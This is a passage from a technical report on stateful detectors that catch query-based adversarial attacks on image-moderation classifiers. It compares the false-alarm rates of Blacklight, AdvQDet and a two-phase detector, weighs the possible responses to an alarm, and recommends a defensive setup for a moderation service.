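This bound gives the direction of the trade-off but no useful estimate of its size. Ordinary attack queries are far closer together than M, so under the formula a detector could catch practically all of them with no false alarms. The bound starts to limit a detector only when attack queries differ about as much as two unrelated photographs do.

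Hooda and colleagues took more informative measurements, testing Blacklight and PIHA, a detector that compares blurred colour patterns, on up to a million ordinary pictures. A higher detection rate always came with more false alarms, and the number of false alarms at a given detection rate rose as the attacker added more random variation to the queries. That variation also made the attacker's estimate of the gradient worse. Attacks such as DPAttack avoid this drawback because they don't estimate a gradient, and they lost little effectiveness when their queries became less alike.

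The price depends on the attacker's budget. If a detector catches each query with probability c, independently of the others, it catches an attack of k queries with probability

1 − (1 − c)^k.

With c at 5%, the detector would catch 40% of ten-query attacks, 92% of 50-query attacks and practically all 300-query attacks. A defender who expects 300 queries can therefore use a cautious threshold, while one who expects ten needs a much higher c and has to accept more false alarms.

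Li and colleagues tested looser matching against attackers who can make large changes to a picture. Lowering Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74%. The table shows the share of attacks detected at each setting. The limits cap the average (root-mean-square) change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Limit | HopSkipJump, more than 25 | HopSkipJump, more than 15 | Boundary Attack, more than 25 | Boundary Attack, more than 15 |
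|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 55% | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 95% |

The moderation service's limit of 32/255 is about 0.125, which is just where detection begins to fail. Each figure comes from only 20 attacks, so the service would have to repeat this test itself.

### How many false alarms to expect

Li and colleagues' figure of 300 million photographs a day for Facebook dates from 2012. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 300,000 false alarms a day. The next table shows the same calculation for each rate they report for Blacklight.

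| Ordinary pictures tested | Setting | False alarms | Alarms per 300 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct pictures from four datasets | Default | Under 0.1% | Up to 300,000 |
| One million ImageNet photographs | Default | 0.37% | 1.1 million |
| Flickr photographs found with the same keyword | Default | 0.37% on average | 1.1 million |
| Frames from videos of faces | Default | 1.74% | 5.2 million |
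| CIFAR-10 | Looser match | 0.74% | 2.2 million |

The rate also varied with the subject, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail" among the 20 Flickr keywords. All these rates may underestimate the rate on a large service, because the detector never held more than about a million pictures in these tests, and every additional stored picture is another possible match.

Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before testing on Flickr and on the videos. Duplicates made up about 1.3% of the Flickr photographs and 5.7% of the video frames, and far outnumbered the false alarms. A real service will receive the same joke or news photograph many times. It can handle exact copies without an alarm by repeating its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

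There is less evidence for other detectors. The designers of *Stateful Detection* chose its 0.1% rate in advance. Ali and colleagues describe the rates for GWAD and Query Provenance Analysis as low but give no figures. *AdvQDet* doesn't report a rate for its own detector, but Ali and colleagues measured it on traffic signs. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced false alarms from 16.4% to 0.5% on stop signs, but only from 90.7% to 31.8% on 30 speed-limit signs. They counted only matches with a different kind of sign, so the full rate must be at least as high.

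### A detector for services with many similar pictures

Stills from a fixed CCTV camera resemble one another as closely as the queries in many attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection*, from June 2026, proposes a detector that tells the two apart by the sequence of the model's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend, while the scores for a camera's stills should go up and down without one.

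The detector works in two phases:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, with some secret randomness, and compares a random selection of strips from each new picture with those from earlier pictures. It accepts fairly loose matches. On ImageNet, eight matching strips out of 75 are enough.
2. It collects matching pictures into groups. Once a group has 15 pictures, the detector takes the class that the model gave the first one and lists every picture's score for that class, in order of arrival. It then tests whether earlier scores help to predict later ones.

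The second phase uses the Ljung–Box test. For n scores, it computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k),

where r_k is the correlation between each score and the one k places later, and the sum runs over the first few values of k. A large Q means that the order of the scores is unlikely to be random. The detector flags a group if random scores would give such a large Q less than 2.5% of the time.

Its designers compared it with Blacklight on 100 sequences of each kind, each 50 pictures long. Each cell in the table gives the number of sequences flagged on CIFAR-10, then the number flagged on ImageNet.

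| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, retuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Random photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with varying noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive CCTV stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Retuning Blacklight to ignore the stills made it miss about half of the attacks, while the new detector separated the stills from the attacks perfectly. Blacklight raised 18 alarms on random ImageNet sequences, a rate of about 0.4% per picture, which is close to the 0.37% that Li and colleagues measured.

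A second test mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 stills. On ImageNet, innocent pictures made up an average of 42% of the pictures Blacklight flagged and 6% of those the new detector flagged. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of the flagged pictures rather than of the innocent ones, so they can't be compared with the rates in the previous section's table.

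The CCTV results may understate how often the detector raises false alarms. Over an evening, fading light could make a camera's scores drift steadily in one direction, much as an attack does. The second test could not show this because the designers shuffled the stills, which removes any trend. The first test kept the stills in order but used short sequences from a few cameras. The detector also tests a growing group repeatedly, and each test adds a small chance of a false alarm.

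Delay is the bigger drawback for a small budget. The detector can't flag an attack with fewer than 15 similar queries, and it took an average of up to 20 queries to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. By then, DPAttack would already have fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on almost half of the photographs. Nobody appears to have tested the detector against DPAttack.

### What to do after an alarm

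Li et al. and *AdvQDet* both compare responses to an alarm. The table adds human review, which suits moderation because a person can judge what a picture shows.

| Response | What the attacker still learns | Effect on an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the picture | Only that the detector flagged it | Has to send a different picture |
| Return a stored answer | Nothing new about the model | May get the wrong answer |
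| Slow down similar uploads | Everything, but later | Waits |
| Ban the account | Everything up to the ban, then more from the next account | Loses the account |
| Hold for human review | The reviewer's decision, perhaps hours later | Waits |

Rejection works only if the detector flags nearly all of the attack's queries. *AdvQDet* recommends rejection only where false alarms are rare, and prefers to return the answer stored for the earlier matching query. In content moderation, that could be dangerous, because the service would publish a forbidden photograph if it matched an earlier harmless one.

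Slowing down similar uploads does little against short attacks. At one similar picture an hour, 400 queries would take almost 17 days, but 40 would take less than two days. Both papers also considered giving the attacker deliberately misleading answers. Li and colleagues rejected the idea because it takes more computing and record-keeping, and *AdvQDet* warns that such answers can still leak information.

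Of the possible responses to an alarm, a ban does the most harm if the alarm is false, and most alarms may be false. Suppose a service receives a million photographs a day, its detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.37%, and one attacker uploads 400 images. Even if the detector flags 98% of the attacker's images, about nine in ten alarms will be false. *AdvQDet* advises banning accounts only in extreme cases.

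Human review avoids that harm but takes staff time. At 30 seconds a picture, one person can check 960 in an eight-hour day. The 3,700 false alarms at this service would need about four reviewers, and the 300,000 at Facebook's scale would need more than 300.

### A decision for the moderation service

Suppose the example service receives a million photographs a day and blocks 1% of them. It should continue to withhold scores, and to close accounts after ten blocked uploads. It should also compare every new upload, from any account, with the pictures it blocked in the past 30 days, and hold any close match for human review.

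It makes sense to compare uploads only with blocked pictures, because an attacker querying a filter can't learn where blocking begins without having some uploads blocked, and the finished picture has to resemble the forbidden original. Two similar holiday photographs would never trigger an alarm, and if the filter blocked someone's picture by mistake, a human would decide on their next attempt. The store would hold about 300,000 fingerprints, which would take up roughly 0.6 gigabytes with Blacklight.

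A small store should also produce fewer false alarms, so the service can use the looser match that Li and colleagues tested. At their false-alarm rate of 0.74%, the service would need about eight reviewers, and probably fewer. No published test covers this arrangement, so the service should first run the detector for two weeks without acting on its alarms.

Blacklight is a reasonable first choice because it is fast and its false alarms are well documented. Its known weakness is an attack with varied queries, which may get all 400 answers. The account limits alone would not stop such an attack, since ten accounts can be enough for the modified RayS. If varied queries defeat Blacklight in the service's own test, AdvQDet is the better candidate, provided it raises few enough false alarms on the service's photographs for the reviewers to handle.

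The two-phase detector acts too late to protect individual pictures, since one account's budget is only 13 to 39 uploads. But it rarely flagged innocent sequences, so the service could use it to decide which groups of accounts to investigate and close. A fast detector with more false alarms should trigger only a delay, because the service needs stronger evidence before it closes an account.

None of this stops an image that the attacker prepares on another model and uploads once. If many attacks succeed in the test at zero queries, the service also needs a hardened classifier, and has to check how many more mistakes that classifier makes on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues combined Blacklight with a set of hardened models on CIFAR-10 and found that neither interfered with the other. The transfer attack in that test never succeeded, but it was an early method, much weaker than current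 ones.

A sensible pass mark would be at most 20 successes on the 400 test pictures within the full budget, with reviewers clearing the queue every day. A service that handles more dangerous material should set a lower mark. After launch, these signs would suggest that the defence is failing:

- Users report published pictures that closely resemble ones the filter had blocked. Each may be a completed attack that the detector missed.
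- Many accounts stop just before their tenth blocked upload. Accounts are then probably cheap, and the larger budget of 4,000 uploads is the realistic one.
- Alarms fall while the number of blocked uploads stays the same. Attackers may have started to vary their queries.
- Reviewers release almost every picture they check, or the queue grows longer than a day. The match is too loose for the pictures that users now send.
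- The attacker gets more answers before the first hold when the operator repeats the test, which should happen after every model update and whenever researchers publish a stronger attack.
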